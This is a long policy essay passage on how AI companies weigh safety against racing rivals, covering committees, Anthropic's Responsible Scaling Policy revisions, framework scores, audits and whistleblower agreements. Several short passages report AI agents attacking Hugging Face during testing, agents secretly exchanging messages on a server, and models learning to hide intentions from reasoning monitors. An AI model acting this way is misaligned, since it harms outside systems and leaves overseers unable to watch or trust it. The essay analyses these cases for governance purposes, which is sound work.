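"Racing to the Precipice" models a race to build AI in which each team chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1, and less safety improves its chance of winning. When no team knows its own or its rivals' capability, the teams choose total safety if μ is at least as large as en. Here μ is how much capability matters relative to safety in deciding who wins, e is the enmity between teams, and n is the number of teams. For two bitter rivals (e = 1) with μ = 1, safety is 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time.

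Even with the cuts, the most capable team wins, as it would have if everyone had taken full precautions. In this example each rival has an expected payoff of 0.25, and both would get 0.5 if they could agree to take full precautions. An executive can therefore sincerely call for a joint slowdown while refusing to slow down alone.

The table shows the chance of disaster in three versions of the model, which differ in what the teams know. The values come from the model's formulas with μ = 1.

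| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity make these races more dangerous, and so does knowing more about the teams' capabilities. When every team can see the others' capabilities, the leader's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by the level of enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so the leader is less careful when a rival is close behind. This is discouraging for companies whose models are a few months apart and whose customers compare them on public leaderboards.

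The result depends on several assumptions. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that a disaster hurts all the firms equally in this model, so a firm is no better off if another firm causes it. In another model, *To regulate or not* (2019), the risk falls only on the developer that skips precautions, which gives each developer more reason to be careful. That model also spreads development over many rounds, so it matters how far developers are from the goal.

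The 2013 model also has a single race with one winner. Real companies release one AI system after another and can watch how their rivals behave, so they have a chance to build trust. In the model, safety work always slows development, which many executives would dispute.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes, more bleakly, that companies can end up racing however large the shared catastrophe might be. Investors normally wait longer when a mistake would cost more, but if the winner gains a large enough advantage, the fear of coming second can outweigh the value of waiting. If a rival is going to release its system anyway, which is the same as setting r at 1, the executive faces the catastrophe whether she waits or not, so it doesn't affect her decision.

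Governments make the same assumption about each other. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) lists four key assumptions behind the case for a national race, including that another country is racing or soon will be. It argues that the case has severe problems even for people who share much of the racers' outlook. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could instead lead countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

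### Staying at the frontier to have influence

Executives at careful companies have a more attractive reason for keeping up with competitors than wanting to win. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) recalls that OpenAI sought far more compute than it had originally planned because its leaders thought this was the only way to stay at the frontier and "influence the impacts of AGI". He gives a similar reason for OpenAI's current work on self-improving AI.

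In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains how one company might influence others. Many people have joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and he asks them to mention it to the companies they turned down, which then become much more interested in it. He calls this a "Race to the Top", but admits that it works better for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Anthropic had earlier argued that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation it wanted. Critics quoted that line back at Amodei in September.

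OpenAI promised to admit outside evaluators soon after Anthropic did, which is some evidence for this influence. But the AI blogger Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company has given evaluators the full employee-like access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. He also objects that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. Amodei concedes that a company can have some influence without leading, so there is a stronger case for staying close to the lead than for being first.

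A bigger problem is that every company can justify cutting precautions by pointing to less careful rivals. Suppose an executive believes her company's AI would be 90% likely to be safe and her rival's only 60%. If she expects a 40% chance of winning the race, the overall chance of a safe outcome is 72%. Cutting some precautions would lower her own figure to 80% but raise her chance of winning to 70%, so the overall chance would rise to 74% and cutting would seem responsible. But if the rival is in fact just as careful and reasons the same way, both companies cut precautions. Neither becomes more likely to win, and the chance of a safe outcome falls from 90% to 80%.

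The executive in this example would need reliable information about how careful the rival company is. Outside evaluators could provide some of it. Reducing hostility between the companies wouldn't solve the problem, because it can arise even if she doesn't dislike her rival.

Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) made a related criticism in September, that any real slowing by Anthropic depended on other companies and governments. Anthropic's later decision to delay pretraining unilaterally partly rebuts this. The decision also counts against the strictest version of the case for keeping up, because Anthropic evidently thought it could lose six weeks without losing its influence.

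### Learning from releases

The best reason for iterative deployment is that laboratory tests leave out much of the world. Pachocki doesn't defend the practice by name, but his description of the science supports it. Researchers have no satisfactory theory of how a model will apply its training to new situations, so they have to find out by experiment. The model's surroundings also change quickly, and it will have to deal with other AI systems, including some that don't exist yet and can't be part of any test. A company may therefore learn more from a limited release than from another month in the laboratory. In 2025, OpenAI's Johannes Heidecke defended the company's shorter tests as a good balance of speed and thoroughness, and this argument would have been a reasonable basis for that defense.

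If Amodei is right that researchers would have learned little from a pause in 2023, a company that had refused to build anything better than its 2023 models would know little about today's problems.

But a company can learn only from failures that it and everyone else survive, as Robinson objected when he left OpenAI. Suppose, for example, that a company releases three models. What it learns from each release halves the chance of a serious failure, from 20% to 10% to 5%. Each model is also more powerful than the last, so the damage from a failure grows tenfold, from $10 million to $100 million to $1 billion. The expected loss then rises from $2 million to $10 million to $50 million, so the danger to the public grows even as the company's record appears to improve.

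Amodei has the same worry about more capable successors to the agents that attacked Hugging Face. He still favours building more capable models, but more slowly.

The company also has to notice its failures. Pachocki writes that OpenAI is becoming less able to rely on reading its models' written reasoning, for three reasons:

- models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which OpenAI often has to supervise in training, and this may teach them to hide bad intentions;
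- they are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning;
- they can do more without writing any reasoning down.

If this continues, several quiet months will be weaker evidence that a model is safe.

The Hugging Face attack also happened during testing, before OpenAI could have learned anything from a release. Neither releasing a model in steps nor delaying its launch prevents such an accident. Iterative deployment is much easier to defend for a chatbot whose bad advice a company can correct than for a model that could break out of its test environment.

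### Does safety need better models, or more chips?

Safety and capability often improve together. Pachocki gives two examples. Training models on people's judgements of their answers was key to making early AI assistants, and OpenAI could monitor written reasoning only once it had built models that reason in writing. If it had stopped before then, it would have missed what became one of its main safety tools. Nolan reports that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic deny that the two inherently conflict, saying that more powerful models seem to follow users' intentions better most of the time.

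The same executives accept that a powerful model can do more harm when it goes wrong. The improvement isn't reliable either, as GPT-6.1 Astra's poor results in alignment tests showed. Pachocki himself warns that alignment may not improve fast enough to keep up with general intelligence. Some safety research had to wait for better models, but researchers don't necessarily need the next one now. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

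Pachocki thinks the strongest reason to train much smarter models quickly is defence. Models are becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems, and he thinks there is little time to secure critical ones. A company that stops training smarter models could leave defenders with worse tools than attackers. This is a good reason to give defenders early access, but a much weaker reason for a general launch. Defenders also need a model they can trust. Pachocki adds that the need for defence must not become "an excuse for recklessness".

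An executive may also refuse a request for chips because the safety team has too few good ideas for using them. Suppose the team has three promising experiments that need 100 chips each. If leadership gives it 1,000 chips, 700 will go to less promising work or sit idle. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence makes such a shortage of ideas plausible. So does Pachocki's doubt that, without help from more powerful AI, anyone will soon have a satisfactory theory of how models generalise.

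But Pachocki also writes that progress on algorithms tends to go with access to compute. If this holds for safety research, a team may be short of ideas because it has too little compute. The explanation also doesn't fit the Superalignment team well, since teams at OpenAI asked for extra compute when they had new projects in mind.

Other kinds of safety work depend less on rare insights. Anthropic says its delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Many may have been minor, but the staff time clearly produced results. The company has also been reviewing its reinforcement learning tasks and pretraining data, as Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports. A shortage of ideas is therefore a better reason to refuse a speculative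 research project than to refuse a security audit.

### Equity and public offerings

Anthropic's customers mostly pay for what they use, but many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. The company warns in its prospectus that it could run short of cash or default if growth slows, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion. He also reads the prospectus as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless its AI helps build the next generation.

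An executive who believes this could see a long pause as a threat to the company's survival. But Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, so it could afford a six-week pause. The financial argument is therefore much stronger against a pivot to safety than against a modest delay.

Critics think the money also distorts executives' judgement. Karpf notes that Anthropic was promoting a potential market of $30 trillion before it sold shares. David Hsu, a Wharton professor, said in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that the company was asking investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while acknowledging that "capability could outpace safety".

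In January 2026, Amodei described the trillions of dollars at stake as a "trap", according to Quartz. In a passage Lockwood quotes, he predicted that the intense commercial race would make it "increasingly hard to focus on addressing autonomy risks", and called legislation the only solution.

Money can affect a decision even when everyone is honest. In the example of the four-week delay, the testers had to cut the risk by more than 4 percentage points to justify the delay. If the evidence supports anything from 2 to 6, an executive whose wealth depends on the launch may sincerely estimate 3, while a tester who has no shares and whose job is to find dangers may just as sincerely estimate 5. Each would suspect that the other's incentives had influenced the estimate.

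Equity can also make executives more careful, since a serious accident could destroy its value. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. The long delay to Mythos supports his claim, though an executive can make some sacrifices and still be biased when deciding whether to make the next one.

### Observations that would tell the explanations apart

An executive who refuses a request may offer whichever reason sounds best, so outsiders learn more from how decisions change with circumstances. A company's records could help to separate the explanations:

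| Explanation for a refusal | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The executive thinks the risk is low | Worse test results change the decision | The decision stays the same whatever the tests find |
| The delay costs too much | Leadership grants cheaper requests that address the same risk | Leadership refuses those too |
| Rivals would cause the harm anyway | Leadership slows down when its lead grows or rivals accept limits, and supports binding rules | It lobbies against rules that would bind everyone |
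| A release will teach more than tests | Leadership sets limits in advance on what it will risk learning by accident | It relaxes those limits as launch day approaches |
| Good research ideas are scarce | Safety teams leave compute unused, or get little from more of it | Teams have worthwhile experiments waiting for chips |
| Financial interests bias the decision | People without equity judge the same evidence differently, and refusals cluster before share sales | Decisions look the same whoever makes them and whenever they make them |

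Some of these signs are ambiguous. A company might oppose a particular rule because it is badly written, and people who turn down equity may have been more cautious to begin with. Comparing many decisions would help, and so would asking executives to write down their estimates of risk, cost and rivals' behaviour before they see a request.

Anthropic's delay is an early test of the argument about rivals. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), and Anthropic still put off its training run. In January it has to decide whether its safety work has gone far enough to begin the run. Amodei has promised that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI couldn't be built safely, but Mowshowitz complains that Amodei doesn't explain how the company would find out. If Anthropic published its conditions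 for starting before deciding, outsiders could at least see whether it had met them or had given in to the pressure to keep up.

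## Committees, trusts and policies that give safety staff formal power

If Anthropic publishes its conditions for starting the next training run, someone will have to decide in January whether the company has met them. Its policy assigns such decisions to the chief executive and one other senior officer. AI companies have also created committees, trusts and written rules meant to keep executives from making these decisions alone.

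To judge how much power one of these bodies has, it helps to know who sits on it, what the company must tell it, whether it can stop a release, who can remove its members, and whether it has ever refused anything. Outsiders can find many of the first four answers in governing documents, but they know very little about refusals, partly because these bodies meet in private.

### OpenAI's advisory group and board committee

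OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reviews the testers' reports and can recommend a delay but can't impose one. Leadership appoints the group's members, so a member who often recommends delays owes their seat to the same executives who can overrule them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives OpenAI 90% for having such a committee but only 50% for how well anyone can challenge management, and notes that leadership "can also make decisions without the SAG's participation".

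The board's Safety and Security Committee has much more authority. It can demand reports and review leadership's decisions, and the board can then reverse those decisions. Sam Altman was on the committee when the board formed it in May 2024. He left that September, when Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members then were Adam D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman in 2023; Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive.

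The committee gained a firmer legal footing in October 2025. OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose as well as profit, and it needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object. They set conditions:

- the committee stays part of the nonprofit, which appoints the company's directors and can remove them;
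- it can require safeguards, and can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it;
- on safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns;
- Kolter sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's, whose meetings he can attend as an observer.

This gives the committee real power to stop a release. OpenAI also made these commitments to public officials, so it can't drop them as easily as a line in its own framework. But when the restructuring took effect, Kolter was the only nonprofit director who didn't also sit on the company's board. The other committee members therefore had to oversee a business they also helped run.

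The committee also can't stop something it doesn't know about. It can demand any report, but it works part-time and has to think to ask. The directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 complained that he had misinformed them about safety reviews. In July 2026, even the managers handling a server crash didn't know that agents had been using the server to exchange messages.

Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that his committee could ask the company to delay a release until certain safeguards were in place. He declined to say whether it had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential. When OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, press accounts attributed the decision to its researchers' concerns rather than to the committee. The committee may still have influenced the decision, since executives may withhold a model if they expect the committee to refuse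 its release.

### Anthropic's officer and its trust

Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions on developing and releasing models, reviews major contracts, interprets the policy and receives complaints about breaches of it (Anthropic). The officer also oversees whether the work has "sufficient resources", which could help a team that lacks the staff or chips to run a required test. That oversight would help less with a speculative research idea, because the policy doesn't require that research.

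Jared Kaplan, a cofounder and the chief science officer, took the post in October 2024. A founder can stand up to other executives more easily than a junior risk manager could, but also shares their interest in the company's success. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores the position at 75%, the highest of any company, but finds it unclear whether the officer should make decisions or challenge them. An officer who has approved a launch is badly placed to challenge it. The policy also has no rules on how to resolve disagreements between the officer and the chief executive, or on who can dismiss the officer.

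Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is more independent of management. As Anthropic described it in 2023, the trustees had no financial stake in the company, chose their own successors, and would gradually gain the right to elect a majority of the board. Shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, but only with a very large majority.

The trust has little direct control over releases, since in most cases it hears about a risk assessment only after the executives have approved it. Anthropic publishes these assessments, which it calls Risk Reports, every three to six months rather than with each new model, so customers may already be using a model by the time the trustees read the full report. The trust's strongest power is to change the directors, which could alter the company's course over several years but is a slow and drastic way to get a few more weeks of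 testing before a release.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to veto proposed reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). Reviewers receive the report at about the same time as the trust does, and the company asks them to comment within 30 days, so their comments too will usually arrive after the executives have decided.

Under these procedures, safety staff who can't stop a release can still expect people outside management to see their objections. Internal experts draft each Risk Report, colleagues criticise it, and the executives must pass the criticism on to the board and the trust along with their decision. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report, and everyone with ordinary clearance gets a version with few redactions. Until July 2026, everyone with ordinary clearance was entitled to the unredacted report. Anthropic narrowed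 access because some information had become too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

An employee who thinks Anthropic has broken its policy can report it to the officer or to at least one executive who doesn't answer to the officer. Complaints about the officer can go to a board member. The company promises to investigate promptly and to tell the board every quarter about all reports, including those it couldn't substantiate. According to Anthropic, since early 2026 staff have also been able to ask informally whether something might be a breach, which should help people who are unsure of the rules and don't want to accuse anyone. It can't help with conduct that the policy allows, and in February 2026 the company changed the policy to allow more.

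### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind has two internal safety councils, both run by senior staff. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, a senior director, have led the Responsibility and Safety Council, which reviews research and projects. Shane Legg, a cofounder, has led the AGI Safety Council, which recommends precautions for more powerful systems. DeepMind's framework leaves important reviews to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" without specifying who sits on them or whether they can stop a release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives the company 12% for risk governance.

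After Google bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating for much more independence, through a legal structure like a nonprofit's. They argued that no single corporation should control very powerful AI. In May 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that the talks had failed. Google planned to have a board staffed mostly by its own executives oversee the work.

In this case, DeepMind's leaders, who normally decide on safety requests, made one themselves, and Google refused it. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, could approve a researcher's request for more testers, but he couldn't make the company independent of Google, which funded it and supplied its compute. The founders may also have wanted independence for its own sake, as many founders do after selling a company. Either way, a researcher who persuades DeepMind's leadership to make a large sacrifice may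 still have to persuade Google.

Meta and xAI have fewer formal structures, at least in the frameworks SaferAI assessed for the same study. Meta's framework mentions a leadership team that makes decisions about dangerous models. Meta promises to stop development if its safeguards fail, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. The promise may no longer apply if another company's model already makes the same attack possible.

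Elon Musk's xAI scored zero both for having a management risk committee and for reporting regularly on risk to senior management or the board. It has said that it may temporarily shut down a system if the risk is "material and unjustifiable", which leaves the decision largely to the judgement of whoever is in charge. A safety researcher who disagreed with the decision would have no risk committee to appeal to.

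Some companies further from the frontier have stricter rules on paper. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, has a governance board that includes its general counsel and its head of technology risk. Naver, a South Korean internet company, leaves final decisions on risk to its board of directors or the board's risk committee. Such rules are easier to adopt for companies whose models are less likely to trigger them.

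### How a framework turns an argument into a rule

Without a written framework, a tester who discovers that a model could help someone make a biological weapon has to convince executives both that the finding is right and that it justifies delaying the launch. A framework can settle the second question in advance by requiring the company to add certain safeguards before going further with a model that has this ability. The tester then only has to establish the finding.

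Anthropic (2026) says its policy did work this way for some time. The policy required better protection against chemical and biological misuse once a model might give serious help to people with modest resources. This made the protection a condition for launch, and staff built increasingly accurate filters to block dangerous requests and answers. The company put the stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3, into effect in May 2025. It believes the policy sped up this work, which is plausible, though Anthropic is judging its own success.

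The rule works only if the test that triggers it gives a clear result. Anthropic found that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't establish that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but those results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic says it chose to be cautious and added the safeguards anyway. When the evidence is this uncertain, safety staff can't rely on the rule alone and have to persuade people again.

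Leadership can also change the rule. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in the last five months of that period. Some revisions strengthened the policy, such as one that gave the trust a say over outside reviewers.

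Other changes made Anthropic's policy easier to comply with. In 2024 the company admitted that it had finished a set of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the deadline to six months. It had good reason to, since the shorter interval had forced teams to test often when they could have been improving their methods. In May 2025, the month it activated the ASL-3 safeguards, it excluded more kinds of malicious employee from the attackers its security had to withstand. It argued that too few employees could steal a model to make much difference to the risk.

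xAI made a bigger change with less explanation. A draft of its framework contained specific limits on dangerous capabilities, and its Grok 4 model, released in July 2025, went beyond the draft's limits for cyberattacks. The final version, published in August, had no such limits, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The same revision dropped a commitment to have outsiders test the safeguards.

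Any one of these changes may be sensible, and a policy that nobody could revise would soon be useless. But leadership has the most reason to revise a rule when following it is about to become expensive, which is also when safety staff most need it to stay in place.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

In October 2024 Anthropic called its Responsible Scaling Policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". The policy required Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put those measures in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment.

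The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It keeps Anthropic's existing safeguards but turns some of the most demanding future ones into recommendations. Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It also promises a delay if all the competitors who have such a model, or soon will, can make a strong case that they have contained the danger, and Anthropic has yet to match them.

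Both promises depend on what other companies are doing, and both apply only to "highly capable" models. A model qualifies only if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automated research. A safety researcher worried about a less capable model can't rely on either promise, although the company says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too.

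Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if it paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Kaplan told TIME that the company "felt that it wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop training, as quoted by Futurism. The company also said that regulation was moving slowly and that it couldn't build some future safeguards alone. RAND, a research organisation, describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible" and likely to need government help. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but the test results were too ambiguous to make a strong case (Anthropic).

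*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the old policy also created a bad incentive. Because crossing a threshold could lead to very costly safeguards or a pause, the company had a reason not to admit that a model had crossed it. For example, on 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic ruled that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required the company to write a full argument that it had reduced the risks from a misaligned model to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a higher one and dropped the requirement. Anthropic still published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so it wasn't simply avoiding the subject.

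Many people felt misled. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the old policy had easily given the impression of "binding ourselves to the mast". He correctly pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise it and had said it might do so if rivals didn't follow similar rules. But the exception had grown. According to Williams and Freund, the first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe, while the second allowed it whenever a rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. They add that Anthropic failed to correct people who thought the pledge was binding.

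Zvi Mowshowitz treated the change as a question of trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he wrote that Anthropic was abandoning many earlier commitments and noted that Karnofsky hadn't worked there when it made them. In a comment quoted under the LessWrong copy of that essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of AI companies, said he would feel "pretty betrayed" if he had ever believed in the policy.

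Williams and Freund, who work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, were also critical at first but became more positive. They had doubted that Anthropic would pause under the old rule, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise it wouldn't keep. They also valued the Risk Reports, which cover some models that only Anthropic's staff use. But they thought the change made it more likely that the company would release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies might copy the weaker promise without the added openness. They suggested that Anthropic could have promised a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or required the board's approval to release models above a certain level of capability. Either would have given safety staff a specific commitment to hold leadership to.

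The rewrite probably made it easier for those staff to get leadership to admit that a model is dangerous, because leadership now loses less by doing so. But it probably also made a delay harder to win, because leadership is freer to go ahead after admitting the danger. In an invented example, leadership under the old rule accepts 30% of warnings that a model has crossed a threshold and delays in 90% of those cases, so 27% of warnings lead to a delay. Under the new rule it accepts 80%, but if only a quarter of those lead to a delay, the share falls to 20%. The new rule is better for safety staff here only if more than about 34% of accepted warnings lead to a delay.

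Anthropic's later behaviour counts somewhat in its favour. It held back Mythos until June 2026 and in November put off its next pretraining run, though no pledge required either delay. But its executives chose those delays, and a researcher who wanted a delay they hadn't chosen would have had no rule to cite.

### How the companies' frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* compares the written commitments of 12 companies, including several that are not at the frontier. Assessors from the nonprofit SaferAI used 65 weighted criteria based on practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave one of seven scores for each criterion, from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and marked down phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher made the first assessment in each area, and two others checked the scores for consistency.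 The overall score gives equal weight to four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance.

| Company | Overall | Governance | Internal audit | Speak-up culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 25% | 90% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 0% | 25% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 25% | 90% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 0% | 10% or less |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 10% | 10% or less |
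| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 10% | 75% |

The median overall score was 18%. Scores were low partly because the companies were measured against standards from nuclear power and aviation, which have had decades to develop their methods. But companies could do much better, especially on governance, by copying each other's best commitments. A company that did this on every criterion would score 54% overall and 75% for governance, where the median was 20%.

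Anthropic's narrow lead comes from that area. In the other three, Anthropic averages about 29% and OpenAI about 33%. The assessors scored the version of Anthropic's policy from before the February 2026 rewrite, which still contained the pledge to pause, so the company's total may now be different.

Anthropic promises anonymity and protection from retaliation, and it also gained credit for speak-up culture by letting complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer go to the board. The paper is slightly inconsistent here. It counts eight companies at 10% or lower, but the scores it gives for the other five, including OpenAI, mean that at most seven could be that low.

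A bigger limitation is that a company can score well for promises it doesn't keep. xAI received 75% for speak-up culture, although its safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025 and it released Grok 4 without the safety documentation its own framework had promised. A company with good private practices but a vague document would score badly. G42's scores also call for some caution because SaferAI helped write its framework. The study is therefore most useful to employees who want to know what their company has promised, or to show their executives that a competitor has promised more.

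### Internal auditors and ethics boards

Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that these companies should have a permanent internal team that checks whether their methods for managing risk work. The auditors don't test models, and they report to the board, usually through its audit committee, rather than to executives.

Many banks and other listed companies organise risk management in three "lines", and Schuett recommends that AI companies do the same. The first line makes the product and is responsible for its risks. The second provides expert help to the first, monitors it and challenges it. The third, internal audit, tells the board whether the other two are doing their jobs. Most safety staff at an AI company would belong to the second line, though a researcher who trains safer models might belong to the first.

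An auditor could have helped with OpenAI's promise to the Superalignment team. The team knew it was short of chips, but had little proof to show anyone outside the company and no agreed way to count the promised 20%. An auditor with access to the allocation records could have asked leadership in the first quarter which definition it was using, and told the directors how much the team had received. The auditor couldn't have ordered anyone to hand over chips, but leadership would have found it harder to let the promise lapse quietly.

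An internal auditor could also take reports from whistleblowers and give directors a more accurate picture of the risk. Schuett accepts that auditing slows a company down, that executives may gain control of the auditors, and that auditors must be skilled enough to recognise bad practice. The last problem is serious because even specialists disagree about which tests to trust. Seven of the 12 companies that SaferAI assessed scored zero for internal audit, including OpenAI and Meta.

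An auditor mostly checks whether a company manages its risks well, while an ethics board can consider whether the company should release a model at all. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier set out the choices a company faces in creating one, including the board's responsibilities, legal structure, members and resources, and whether its decisions should bind the company. The last choice matters most when safety staff and leadership disagree. An advisory board can strengthen an argument that executives are already willing to hear. A board whose decisions are binding can stop a release, but executives then have more reason to fill it with people who agree with them.

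These proposals help with some requests more than others. An engineer who says the company skipped a required test can take that complaint to an auditor. If the company is following all of its rules, someone who wants it to pivot to safety has no violation to report to an auditor and would need an ethics board with a very broad remit.

### Outside evaluators, the White House accord and audit laws

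A safety researcher's finding is harder to dismiss when somebody outside the company has confirmed it. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 could help safety staff mainly by providing that confirmation. With an employee's access, they could read the same test results as the researcher and tell leadership whether the researcher is exaggerating. Mowshowitz complains that neither company has given the evaluators everything it promised. If a company shows them only selected results, they can't confirm a finding that depends on the rest.

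The outside review of the Hugging Face attack left out what staff had noticed in May. Evaluators already working inside the company might have heard about the agents' message board then, and could have reported it to someone more senior without worrying about their next promotion.

Evaluators also need to be free to publish what they find. None of the 12 companies in SaferAI's study promised not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. Anthropic's current policy goes some way towards such a promise. Its outside reviewers can't own a stake in the company or have close personal relationships with anyone who works there, and they may criticise it publicly as long as they don't reveal confidential details. But Anthropic has to commission a full review only if the trust asks for one, or if a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information that a reasonable safety researcher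 would consider important.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, signed an accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press and Forbes reported. The accord is voluntary and can't be enforced in court. It could still help employees press for an auditor if their company doesn't have one yet, because the chief executive has publicly agreed to it. But a company could satisfy the accord with a committee that rarely meets and an auditor who looks only at paperwork.

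Laws give requests from safety staff more force. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its framework. A tester who warns executives that they are about to break the framework is also warning them about a possible fine. The fine is small for companies of this size, and SaferAI's assessors note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. The law may also lead companies to promise less, because a vague framework is harder to violate.

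An audit law, such as the one in Illinois, has an advantage over a company policy or the accord because executives can't rewrite it. But an audit's value depends on what the auditor examines. Anthropic already commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year, but limits it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Within that limit, an auditor could confirm that a researcher's warning reached the right officer, but not that the officer was wrong to reject it.

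## Speaking outside the company: contracts, dismissals and legal protection

If the right officer hears an employee's warning and rejects it, the employee can still tell a regulator, an independent researcher or a journalist. Even if employees never do, that possibility gives executives more reason to deal with their concerns. But if staff expect to lose their jobs or savings for speaking outside the company, leadership can refuse a request and assume the matter will end there.

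### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a promise never to criticise the company. Vox, which revealed the terms that month, reported that people who signed weren't allowed to acknowledge the promise existed. Staff who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had lost confidence in OpenAI's leadership, refused to sign the agreement. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. The agreement would have stopped him not only from revealing technical secrets, as an ordinary confidentiality agreement would, but also from telling the public that he no longer trusted the company with AGI, even though saying so would reveal no secret.

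Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he was embarrassed by the clause allowing it to do so and hadn't known about it. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI this power. He may have signed them without noticing the clause.

A threat like this can work even if the company never carries it out. Suppose an employee holds $2 million in vested equity and thinks there is a 5% chance she will lose it if she criticises a launch after she leaves. Speaking would cost her $100,000 on average, while most of the benefit would go to other people. She may well stay quiet, and the company can truthfully say that it has never cancelled anyone's equity.

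Within days of the Vox report, OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. It also removed the ban on criticism from its standard agreement and released most former staff from it. Sayidali and colleagues credit media coverage for these changes, and the timing supports their view.

The change also helps current employees, because a researcher who loses a budget argument could now resign and describe the outcome publicly, as long as she revealed no technical secrets.

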